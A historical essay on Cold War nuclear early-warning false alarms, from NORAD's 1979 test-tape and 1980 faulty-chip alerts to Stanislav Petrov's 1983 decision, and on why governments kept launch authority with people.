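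## What happened when American computers reported attacks that were not there?

On 5 October 1960 an early-warning radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles heading for North America. The radar had picked up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway. The report put NORAD on its highest level of alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, which took this detail from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns to reduce nuclear risks.

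Many retellings add that the computers were 99.9 per cent certain of an attack, but that figure lacks good support. The official history is *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a once top-secret study by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The National Security Archive cites that study in its summary of the incident, but wrote only that the echoes generated a report of an attack and that people quickly understood it was false. The summary gives no percentage and does not name who recognised the mistake.

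The radar was working and had detected a real object that its designers had apparently not allowed for. Wiener thought safety devices could do little about this kind of danger. The most serious false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began instead in the computers that handled the sensors' data.

### How officers checked a warning

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system for the Armed Services Committee in 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described four command posts that received warnings: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland.

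Satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which detected missiles launched from submarines, sent their data directly to all four posts. NORAD's computers also analysed the data and sent the results to the other three posts. An officer in Nebraska could therefore compare two reports of the same submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. The radars that tracked land-based missiles reported only to NORAD, but the satellites should have detected those missiles too.

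If a signal needed explaining, duty officers held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could take first steps to protect aircraft and command posts. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would include the President. Nobody had called one as of October 1980.

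### Six minutes in November 1979

The fullest account of the alarm of 9 November 1979 is a secret memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. Odom forwarded it to Brzezinski on 21 November (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). When the alarm occurred, the American war plan had included a launch-on-warning option for less than six weeks.

A simulated Soviet attack, meant for testing, appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD staff could not tell at once that it was false, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass missile raid, and an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

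Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, who had warning data straight from the sensors, noticed features that a real mass attack could not have produced. Doubts also began at NORAD after about a minute. Its display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars detected none and the satellites showed no launches, though both systems were working normally. Brown wrote that the officers conclusively judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

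By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which the President could control American forces in a nuclear war. Neither Carter nor Brown was on board.

If submarines near the coast had really fired at Washington, six minutes would have been most or all of the time available. The officers may also have taken longer than Brown reported. The National Security Archive wrote in its introduction to documents it published in 2020 that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. The two missile counts may be compatible, because Brown's covered only submarine missiles. The timings are harder to reconcile, unless NORAD took longer than the other command posts to reject the warning.

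### Was it just the wrong tape?

According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its new computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation "inexplicably" reached the regular warning display. The test was intentional, but its data should not have reached officers who were watching for a real attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the more common account, that a technician put a training tape into a NORAD computer by mistake. The Archive called that account a distortion. A tape probably did play some part, because the State Department told NATO allies that the system had transmitted part of a test tape by mistake.

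NORAD never established how this happened. A review board, similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents, worked for four months and ran its final test on 14 February 1980. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not reproduce the precise failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

The command had recognised the danger beforehand. Its officials had asked for a separate computer to run tests on but could not get the money. After the alarm, the government built a separate test centre for $16 million.

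Brown assured Carter in November that he had made a recurrence impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two cases in March 1980, a day apart, in which test data passed as real. On 5 March a computer at a new Pave Paws site treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March a wrongly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as real.

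A general was monitoring each test, and the staff recognised both errors immediately. Participants and users had received 72 hours' notice of the second test. No forces reacted. The new precautions had prepared people for test data entering the live system but had not prevented it.

### Did nuclear forces go on alert?

Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated in November and that nobody ordered a higher state of alert for any American nuclear forces. Later accounts disagree. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, said that bomber and missile forces went on "full alert". According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. The New York Times, as cited by Gulf News, reported only a "low level alert" at missile bases.

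Brown's version is more believable than the claim of a full alert. He was writing secretly, within two weeks of the event, to a President who could have asked the Air Force for its records. But he had a motive to reassure Carter, and he might not have counted a small precaution at the missile bases as a higher alert. Some later writers may have confused the November false alarm with the one the following June, when bomber crews certainly started their engines.

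### Twos instead of zeros

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a fault replaced some of those zeros with twos, so a routine message could show 2 missiles, or 200.

Brown reported the first three incidents to Carter on 7 June, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May the display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Officers recognised an anomaly and took no action, though NORAD began a technical investigation. The second incident, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. Brown's report and the Senate investigation give this sequence:

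| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine missiles. The count soon jumps to 200. |
| Less than 2 | The duty controller sends alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 6 | The display shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a missile display conference. |
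| Soon after | The Pentagon's display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already. |
| 32 | The Pentagon ends a threat assessment conference. |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert. |

The officers at the command posts caught the error. When Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD about the first missiles, NORAD saw no sign of them. Hart and Goldwater listed three things that convinced the officers within minutes that the attack was not real: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screen received its information by another route and never showed the false data. The other posts could therefore check their data against NORAD's, but NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending out.

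A computer error started the incident, and the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end it and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also required precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave. People following the procedure sent it up even though they knew NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

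The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June, while NORAD was trying to find its cause by running the equipment in the same arrangement as three days earlier. Engineers had changed a program to recognise a repeat, but the change did not work. Crews started their engines again. Officers held a missile display conference two minutes after the first false display, NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the warning, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House note written that day, adds that the emergency command post did not move this time.

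### A suspected 46-cent chip

Investigators traced the twos to an integrated circuit in a device that put NORAD's results into messages. Newspapers emphasized the chip's price, 46 cents. Ford Aerospace, working with NORAD engineers, concluded that the chip had caused the June incidents. Several laboratories examined tarnish on its pins but ruled that out as the reason for the failure. The identification was still not quite certain. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

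The design of the messages was a more serious fault than the chip. Any circuit can fail, but this one could imitate an attack because NORAD was using blank attack warnings to test its telephone lines. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also blamed the lack of checks on outgoing messages. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) and the Senate report describe the main repairs:

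- NORAD switched to ordinary communications tests that contained no missile numbers.
- New programs compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.
- A new display showed NORAD's officers what the other command posts were receiving, and an alarm alerted them whenever the system sent an attack warning.
- At Strategic Air Command, the duty officer normally had to compare NORAD's report with data from the sensors before alerting the crews. Previously, any indication of an attack had been enough.

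Engineers also added a mathematical check. The sending computer calculates a number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. In a much simpler version than NORAD's, the check number might be the sum of the digits, so a message of 000 would carry a 0. If a fault changed the message to 200, the digits would add up to 2, and the receiving computer would detect the mismatch. This works only if the sending computer calculates the number before the fault changes the message, so NORAD also needed the programs that traced each message from the beginning.

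Hart and Goldwater thought government rules that slowed computer purchases had left NORAD with obsolete equipment. GAO found no evidence that those rules had caused the false alarms. It blamed the computer system's broader weaknesses on divided management and on an order from the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force to use standard military computers, which were poorly suited to processing warnings as they arrived. The system contained 84 computers and more than ten million program instructions, and was about five years behind schedule.

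Some weaknesses lasted much longer than the faulty chip. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), GAO told Congress that the system still used incompatible computers and NORAD's command centre still had no uninterruptible power supply.

### Did Brzezinski get the call?

In the best-known story about these alarms, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning on 9 November 1979 to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles are on their way. Brzezinski asks for confirmation, and Odom calls back to say there are 2,200. Brzezinski does not wake his wife, because he expects everyone to be dead within half an hour. He is about to telephone the President when he learns from a third call that it is a false alarm.

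Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote in his 1996 memoir that he had heard this story from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive treated it as fact in 2012. Documents published since then make it doubtful, at least in that form.

The story fits June 1980 better than November 1979. The alarm of 3 June began at about 2:26 a.m., and 2,200 looks like one of the faulty chip's totals because it contains only twos and zeros. Kimball also dated the call to 3 June. But the story's ending, in which someone has mistakenly put exercise tapes into the computer, matches the November alarm.

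Odom's papers do not clearly support either date. The National Security Archive quotes his comment on the 3 June conference: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". That would be a strangely mild remark from a man who had told his superior that night that 2,200 missiles were on their way, but it is too brief to rule the story out.

Odom had a frightening night a month before the November alarm. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put him into a threat assessment conference, which he described to Brzezinski the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). One of three West Coast radars had indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules required the duty officer to start a call that included Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but at first he considered it without doing so.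 The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Brzezinski may have remembered several alarms as one, or Gates may have combined them when he retold the story. The Gates passage is therefore poor evidence of how close anyone came to waking Carter.

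### How often did alarms occur?

Routine signals reached the duty officers every day. Hart and Goldwater published counts for 1979 and the first half of 1980:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences about a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

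Officers considered a possible threat to North America about three times every two weeks in 1979, and almost twice as often in early 1980. Most of these cases were not false alarms in the strict sense, because the satellites had detected real infrared light, similar to a missile's, from other sources in the atmosphere or on the ground. A less sensitive detector would have produced fewer such signals, but it might also have missed a real launch.

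The table is a poor guide to computer errors. The routine conferences all resulted from sensors detecting something or from changes to the sensors themselves. Before June 1980, NORAD didn't record when a computer or communications device generated false data. Its spokesmen guessed that this might happen two or three times a year.

The rocket body, the test attack and the chip each caused one of the four threat assessment conferences. The other, in March 1980, followed the Soviet Union's launch of four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands to train its troops. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. GAO listed a fifth conference on 6 June, but the Senate report and the White House note written that day both contradict it.

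Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) describes an earlier conference, on 21 June 1978, that ended after seven minutes when NORAD found a computer error in the PARCS radar system. An attack had seemed very unlikely from the start because this radar came near the end of the warning sequence.

### Brown's confidence in people

Brown concluded from the November alarm that the design of the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". He thought the redundant warning paths and the officers' good sense had worked as intended, and the record of that day supports him. But the officers recognized the false attack because they could compare the display with data from working sensors, not because of intuition. They would have been in a much worse position if the same fault had affected both the sensors and the display.

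The false alarms of June 1980 shook Defense Secretary Harold Brown's confidence in the computers. On 7 June he told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that these incidents, unlike the one in November 1979, came from a hardware or software failure. He also worried that officers who had seen repeated false alarms might ignore a real one. He promised that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but would fix the problems with as little publicity as possible.

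Six days later, Brown (1980) sounded much more certain in *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum suggesting answers to public questions about the alarms. He wrote that human safeguards would catch every false alert, however it arose, and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. Because he was proposing answers for public use, his earlier warning is probably a better guide to what he thought. Officers had caught a handful of false alarms, but this could not show that they would catch all of them.

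Brown had a better argument about the bombers. In the 1950s and 1960s Strategic Air Command had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. It now kept them on the ground and relied on warning to get them airborne before an attack hit. Crews therefore had to react to signals that would probably prove false, but starting the engines was much less dangerous than keeping armed bombers permanently in flight.

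Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980. They pointed out that many more steps, all under senior civilian and military control, would have had to follow before the bombers could attack. GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true if "reactions" meant sending up bombers, which commanders could recall.

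The senators were less comfortable about what might happen in a real attack. They noticed an "air of confusion" on 3 June after officers had decided that the data was wrong. It was unclear whether the same officers could have changed their minds in time if real missiles had followed the false warning. Checklists would help people under such pressure but could not cover every situation. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to separate the officers who decided whether an attack was happening from those who would respond to it.

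In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside inquiry rather than let the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command investigate the problem alone. He also wanted command systems that could survive an attack, so that a President could respond at a time of his own choosing and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". More reliable computers would have reduced false alarms without giving the President more time.

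### The Soviet protest

On 14 November 1979 the Soviet ambassador delivered a secret message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to Carter. Brezhnev called the previous week's alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that there should be no errors in such matters. He was particularly disturbed by press reports that nobody had told Carter, his Secretary of Defense or other responsible officials about it at the time.

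Odom did not believe the concern was genuine. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, he called the message the first shot in a propaganda campaign and pointed out that the official Soviet news agency was already taking the same line. NATO was about to decide whether to put new American missiles in Europe, and he feared Moscow would use the incident to mobilise opponents of nuclear weapons. He recommended a sharp reply.

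Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Americans could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying. In a memorandum to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, which Vance may never have received, he wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". The numbers that Hart and Goldwater published the following year support his claim about frequency, but his charge of complacency is harder to judge. The officers on duty took each alarm seriously, but NORAD could not get money for a separate test computer until after the accident that one might have prevented.

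Shulman lost the argument over the reply. On 4 December an American official told the Soviet embassy that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets answered that they had not wanted a quarrel and had acted out of "profound and natural concern".

The reply did not address how an American false alarm might look from Moscow. Gromyko had raised this in 1958, when he warned that each side could mistake the other's precautions for the start of an attack. In June 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American bombers preparing to leave might set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could not rule this out, and said he hoped the Soviets had "as secure a system as we do".

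## Did Stanislav Petrov prevent a nuclear war in 1983?

The Soviet early-warning system also produced false alarms, and the most famous came on the night of 26 September 1983. Satellite data indicated that the United States had fired five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the shift, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Petrov probably did not prevent a war, because Soviet leaders were very unlikely to launch missiles on satellite data alone. But he made the right judgement under great pressure, and journalists and film-makers have since called him the man who saved the world.

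Most of the evidence about that night comes from memory. Podvig writes that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are "virtually nonexistent". Petrov described the alarm in interviews many years later. His commander, Colonel General Yury Votintsev, made the alarm public after the Soviet Union collapsed, and outsiders know about the official inquiry mainly from his 1993 memoir.

### A system nine months old

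Soviet engineers began developing early-warning satellites in the early 1970s, hoping to give their leaders more time. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that Soviet radars could not detect warheads until they rose above the horizon, which left fifteen minutes of warning at most. Satellites watching the American missile fields might extend this to about thirty minutes. Podvig now doubts that the satellites gave the leaders any more time to decide, though the satellites could confirm an attack independently.

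The military formally accepted the satellite system, Oko (Russian for "eye"), in December 1982. By Podvig's count, it had seven working satellites the following September. They took turns watching the United States from elongated orbits. A computer processed their data to determine whether a missile had taken off, and operators could also view the sensor images directly.

### Five launches

Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south of Moscow, when a siren sounded shortly after midnight and a panel lit up with the word "launch". He told the Associated Press that his team was close to panic (*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015). He said the computer rated the alarm's reliability as "highest" (*Stanislav Petrov*, BBC, 2013). It then reported a second launch, then three more, and the warning changed from "launch"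 to "missile strike".

The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the operators watching the visual channel could see no missiles. Petrov telephoned the command centre of the army that ran the early-warning satellites and radars and reported that the alarm was false.

Some accounts add that Petrov relied on the fact that ground radars had detected no missiles. In the first few minutes this was very weak evidence of a false alarm, because the radars could not yet have detected real missiles. The satellite picture was more useful because it let people check how the computer had interpreted the signal, although it came from the same sensors as the alarm and so could not expose every fault in them.

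Petrov told the BBC that he felt relief only after 23 minutes, when nothing had exploded. The radars should have shown earlier that the alarm was false, because by General Korobushin's figures they would have tracked real missiles roughly 16 minutes after launch.

### Sunlight on clouds

Oko's sensors were built to detect the infrared light of a missile's exhaust. Clouds reflect infrared light from the Sun, so to keep the system from confusing the two, the designers had the satellites view the American missile fields almost edge-on, through a thick layer of air that would absorb most of the reflected sunlight. A missile would soon climb above most of that air.

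Forden and his co-authors worked out where the satellite, the missile fields and the Sun were when the siren sounded. Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. A straight line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have pointed to the Sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox this alignment could have made them act as mirrors. If the clouds were high, the air would have absorbed little of the reflected light. As one cloud after another reflected sunlight towards the satellite, the computer would have counted more launches.

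Forden and colleagues called this explanation a guess and did not establish that there were high clouds over Malmstrom. The Associated Press later reported the reflection as the known cause. The explanation has some indirect support. The year after the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic. The backup saw the missile fields from a very different angle, so the Sun could not produce the same reflection for both satellites at once.

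The official commission, which answered to the defence minister, reportedly blamed software for misprocessing the signal in difficult lighting. This fits the reconstruction, since the Sun could have caused the signal and the software could have failed to reject it. The American radar in Greenland had failed similarly in 1960, when it picked up real echoes from the Moon.

By Petrov's account, the alarm had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks. If they all examined the same light from the same satellite, passing all of them was only slightly stronger evidence of a launch than passing one. Petrov found it suspicious that the signal had passed them so easily.

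### Why did he doubt the computer?

Petrov's training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he thought nobody would start a war with five. This reasoning was sensible, but it could have misled him if the Americans had tried to kill the Soviet leaders before launching their main attack. Blair (2014) describes secret American studies, obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, which concluded that a few Soviet weapons could destroy the leadership in Washington and its means of sending launch orders. A Soviet officer could have imagined a similar attack on Moscow.

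Petrov also did not expect an attack without warning. Relations were bad, but Soviet officers generally assumed that a nuclear war would grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war. He distrusted the satellite system too. It was new, it had given false alarms before, and its operators knew its reliability was in question.

None of this made him certain. He told both interviewers that he had put the odds at about even, so he sounded more certain in his report to headquarters than he was. Even at those odds, "false alarm" was the better answer. If he reported a false alarm and the attack was real, the radars would detect the missiles within about a quarter of an hour. If he confirmed an attack that wasn't real, the radars would show nothing, but his superiors might have spent those minutes preparing for war. Petrov, however, told the BBC he had known that nobody could correct a mistake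 of his.

Petrov also thought another officer would have confirmed the attack, because he was the only one on his team with a civilian education and his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. He may have been right, but no one has published what his colleagues thought.

Petrov's superiors did not reward him. Petrov said that they reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook, and that investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for a system that had gone into service too soon. Podvig thinks Petrov deserves credit for contradicting a system whose computers the Soviet military was proud of, and told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that this had taken "courage and guts".

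### Did the alarm stop with Petrov?

In the popular account, only Petrov received the warning, and he did not pass it on. Kimball, for example, wrote that Petrov defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. The BBC article includes the same claim, but also describes him calling army headquarters to report a malfunction.

The equipment had apparently already passed the alarm on. Podvig believes it went automatically from Serpukhov-15 to the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed the same route. Forden and his co-authors had suspected this in 2000, because Petrov remembered people calling him for more information. If Petrov broke a rule, it was probably the one he described to the BBC, which required him to judge an attack by the computer's data and not by what the visual operators saw.

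The 2000 article, which Podvig co-wrote, called the incident "all but disastrous". By 2025 he had concluded that the danger was "somewhat exaggerated". Officers at three higher levels could examine the alarm, and he thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's help. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and he has found no evidence that anyone there considered acting on this one.

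"Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki. He thinks that if the General Staff and the political leaders had believed the warning, they would at most have sent the preliminary command, which was not an order to fire. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions, and there would have been none.

This argument relies on Podvig's view that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning, which other experts dispute. But his conclusion about Petrov can hold even if that view is wrong. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leaders would have waited for the radars to confirm an attack. Even Korobushin, who said that the military did aim to launch on warning, described the same wait. On all three accounts, a satellite warning alone would not have been enough for a launch.

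### What if he had confirmed the attack?

The first argument for a greater danger is the state of Soviet–American relations. Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, describes how Soviet intelligence had been on alert since 1981 for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. A programme called RYAN collected those signs, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, also had a computer model of the balance of power. In March 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced his plan for missile defences. On 1 September Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was also preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe.

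Fischer concluded that the Soviet fear of war was real. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) support him, including a report that the fear seemed to affect the elite as well as ordinary people. In November the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, acknowledged in the party newspaper Pravda that the Soviets could not tell a NATO exercise from an actual attack. He may have written this partly to turn readers against the new American missiles, but a Soviet military journal made the same point the following February, in an analysis of NATO's 1983 exercises.

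Much of this evidence dates from after the alarm. Able Archer, the NATO exercise that is supposed to have frightened Moscow most, did not happen until November. Even so, the earlier events could have made an attack seem more believable to officials than it did to Petrov.

Blair also disagreed with Podvig about Soviet policy. In his 2014 article, he wrote that the Soviet Union had followed the United States in adopting an "accident-prone" policy of launch on warning. If he was right, Soviet leaders had less time to discover a mistake, and a report from Serpukhov-15 mattered more.

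A wrong report from Petrov would have carried particular weight because he was the senior officer closest to the equipment. Officers above him might have assumed that his team had already ruled out a malfunction. Each command centre that agreed would have made it harder for the next to object, even though they all relied on one satellite. The leaders might have sent the preliminary command within minutes, since it would not have committed them to war.

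After that, a second accident, such as a computer fault at a radar station, could have been much more serious than usual because it might have seemed to confirm the attack. If the Soviet Union had also put its forces on a higher alert, the United States might have noticed and done the same, as Gromyko had warned in 1958. Podvig's argument that nobody considered acting is weaker here than it looks, because so few documents are available that outsiders would probably not know if somebody had.

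Still, if Petrov had reported the alarm as real, a launch would have required several more mistakes. The other command centres would have had to believe in an attack of only five missiles, and the leaders would have had to fire even though the radars showed nothing, unless the radars failed at the same time. By reporting a false alarm, Petrov made an unlikely disaster less likely. This was worth doing, especially since he could not know how his superiors would behave, but it was a smaller achievement than preventing an imminent war.

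### Other Soviet false alarms

The radars that would have contradicted Petrov's computer could also give false reports. On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar site in the Soviet Far East. Without telling his superiors, the unit's commander demonstrated the system by running the main computer in training mode, with data simulating a missile attack from China. The resulting alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. Officers at the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

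Podvig takes this case from a 2003 Russian history of the country's missile and space defences. The incident happened almost two years before a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens, and in both cases test or training data went out as though it were real. The Soviet commander had at least started the program on purpose, so someone at the site could explain the alarm as soon as headquarters asked.

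A related error occurred in March 1979, when operators used the path of an American missile to calibrate their equipment and the Soviet system processed it as a real attack. No one began the procedure for a retaliatory launch in either case.

These incidents weaken the assumption that radar could always have reliably confirmed an attack. But a false radar report would have confirmed the 1983 satellite alarm only if it had shown a similar attack at the right time, and independent faults would rarely coincide that closely. A single fault in the computers that combined the satellite and radar data would have been more dangerous.

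The best-known later case was on 25 January 1995, when a Russian radar near Olenegorsk, in the far north-west, detected a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the radar operators had probably not received it, and the rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the same site. In The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*, President Boris Yeltsin claimed that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's flight with his generals. Smithsonian Magazine accepts this and calls it the only known use of a nuclear briefcase in response to a possible attack. Podvig doubts it happened. No well-informed, disinterested source has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Yeltsin also had a motive to look decisive, as The Independent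 reported at the time that he was desperate to restore his authority during the war in Chechnya. It also reported that the world had not been in real danger. If Yeltsin did open the suitcase, he and his generals could have sent at most the preliminary command, and there is no account of them doing so.

### The order that almost nobody obeyed

In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig's source for this is Yarynich's 2003 book. The order apparently reached about thirty centres, from the central command post down to individual divisions. One division put its unit on alert, but all the others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

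Nobody had ordered a launch, and an alert alone could not have caused one. The case is useful because these officers received what looked like a command from a machine, which they were trained to carry out, whereas Petrov had to judge whether a report was true. Nearly all the officers disregarded the apparent command. This counts against Petrov's belief that professional soldiers would simply have followed the computer, though ignoring an unexplained alert in peacetime was surely easier than dismissing a report of five approaching missiles.

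Podvig does not explain in his summary how the centres recognised the error, or why one division behaved differently. If each centre examined the order separately, this would be strong evidence that human judgement can stop a faulty command. But they may have telephoned one another, or the central command post may have told the rest that it had not issued the order, in which case the twenty-nine correct decisions might have depended on a single check.

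The division that obeyed shows the limits of relying on most crews to refuse. If the machine had produced a valid launch order in a system ready to transmit it, one obedient division could have started a war while the rest of the force refused. The codes and the peacetime block on launch orders protected against that without depending on every crew being suspicious.

A government that depended on retaliation would also have worried about the officers who refused. They were right to ignore this order, but a genuine one might also have arrived suddenly and without explanation. Commanders who had received a false order from the equipment had good reason to hesitate over the next one. Leaders could reduce that hesitation by making orders easier to verify, or they could bypass the crews, as Perimeter's command missiles later did.

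## Why did governments keep the launch decision with people?

Governments kept the launch decision with people mainly because leaders did not want to give the choice away, officials distrusted the sensors, and both countries had built enough protected missiles that they could wait before launching. There is far less evidence that anyone changed a plan because of Wiener's warnings or a film. The forecast that machines would get this authority had some basis, since Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger before their superiors rejected it.

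### Leaders wanted to choose for themselves

In April 1958 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked Eisenhower for a "fully agreed and understood procedure" for deciding to retaliate against a Soviet attack. He had good reason to ask, because the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Britain. But according to the National Security Archive, American leaders wanted to preserve their freedom of action. The agreement of June 1958 repeated that the two governments would decide "in the light of the circumstances at the time".

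A government that would not promise always to consult its closest ally was unlikely to commit itself to following a computer's rule. This is an inference, because nobody in the exchange had proposed a computer. Eisenhower did share the power to decide by giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, but those commanders could still judge the circumstances.

New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that launch authority is the last power a national leader would hand to a computer, but admits that Perimeter may be a counterexample. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and predicts that politics will always keep AI from holding that authority. The record can't support a claim about all future leaders, since some might want to frighten an enemy by giving up their own control over a launch.

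### Locks, sensors and silos

Fear of an unauthorised launch changed policy. It led Kennedy to order coded locks in 1962, and Podvig writes that Soviet designers studied how many people should take part in the decision. But this was largely a fear of people, such as a mad general or a thief, so it could also have led to more automation. A government that distrusts its officers can require a second officer or a code, or it can replace the officers with a machine.

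Distrust of sensors is better documented. The American planners who opposed firing on a false warning in 1960 knew that only the Bomb Alarm System could give definitive information about nuclear explosions until new radars were ready. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet officials at first ruled out launch on warning partly because their warning systems were not good enough. Podvig adds that the Soviet procedure allowed leaders to order a launch without depending on uncertain warning data. Danilevich, the General Staff's adviser on doctrine, gave the most direct reason for rejecting a launch machine when he said the military had found such systems too dangerous and unreliable.

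By 1979 American planners trusted the sensors enough to put launch on warning into the war plan, but still left the decision to the President. Distrust of sensors explains their earlier reluctance to launch quickly better than it explains why a person kept the power to refuse.

Governments could more easily leave the launch decision with people when their forces could survive an attack, because nobody had to decide before the first warhead landed. One of McNamara's reasons for not deploying the MIDAS warning satellites was that hardened silos protected the missiles. Podvig writes that Soviet forces were not under "use them or lose them" pressure, because the planned retaliation needed only a small part of them.

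Computers were harder to protect than missiles in silos. The Air Force expected Soviet missiles to destroy the SAGE air-defence network long before the first bombers crossed the Arctic Circle, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs. A central computer with launch authority would have given an enemy another target worth hitting first.

The United States adopted a launch-on-warning option even though its submarines at sea allowed it to wait before retaliating. George W. Bush warned as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of an accidental launch, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Neither changed the quick-reaction posture as President. The National Security Archive suggests that they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

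### Did warnings and films change policy?

Most of the famous fiction came too late to explain the main American safeguards. Eisenhower approved Positive Control for bombers in 1958. Kennedy ordered the coded locks in June 1962, and the films of *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe* followed in 1964. The novel *Red Alert* appeared early enough to have influenced Kennedy, but the timing alone does not show that he or his advisers acted on it.

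*SAC Command Post*, the Air Force's unused reply to *Dr. Strangelove*, is evidence of concern about public opinion, not of a change in procedure.

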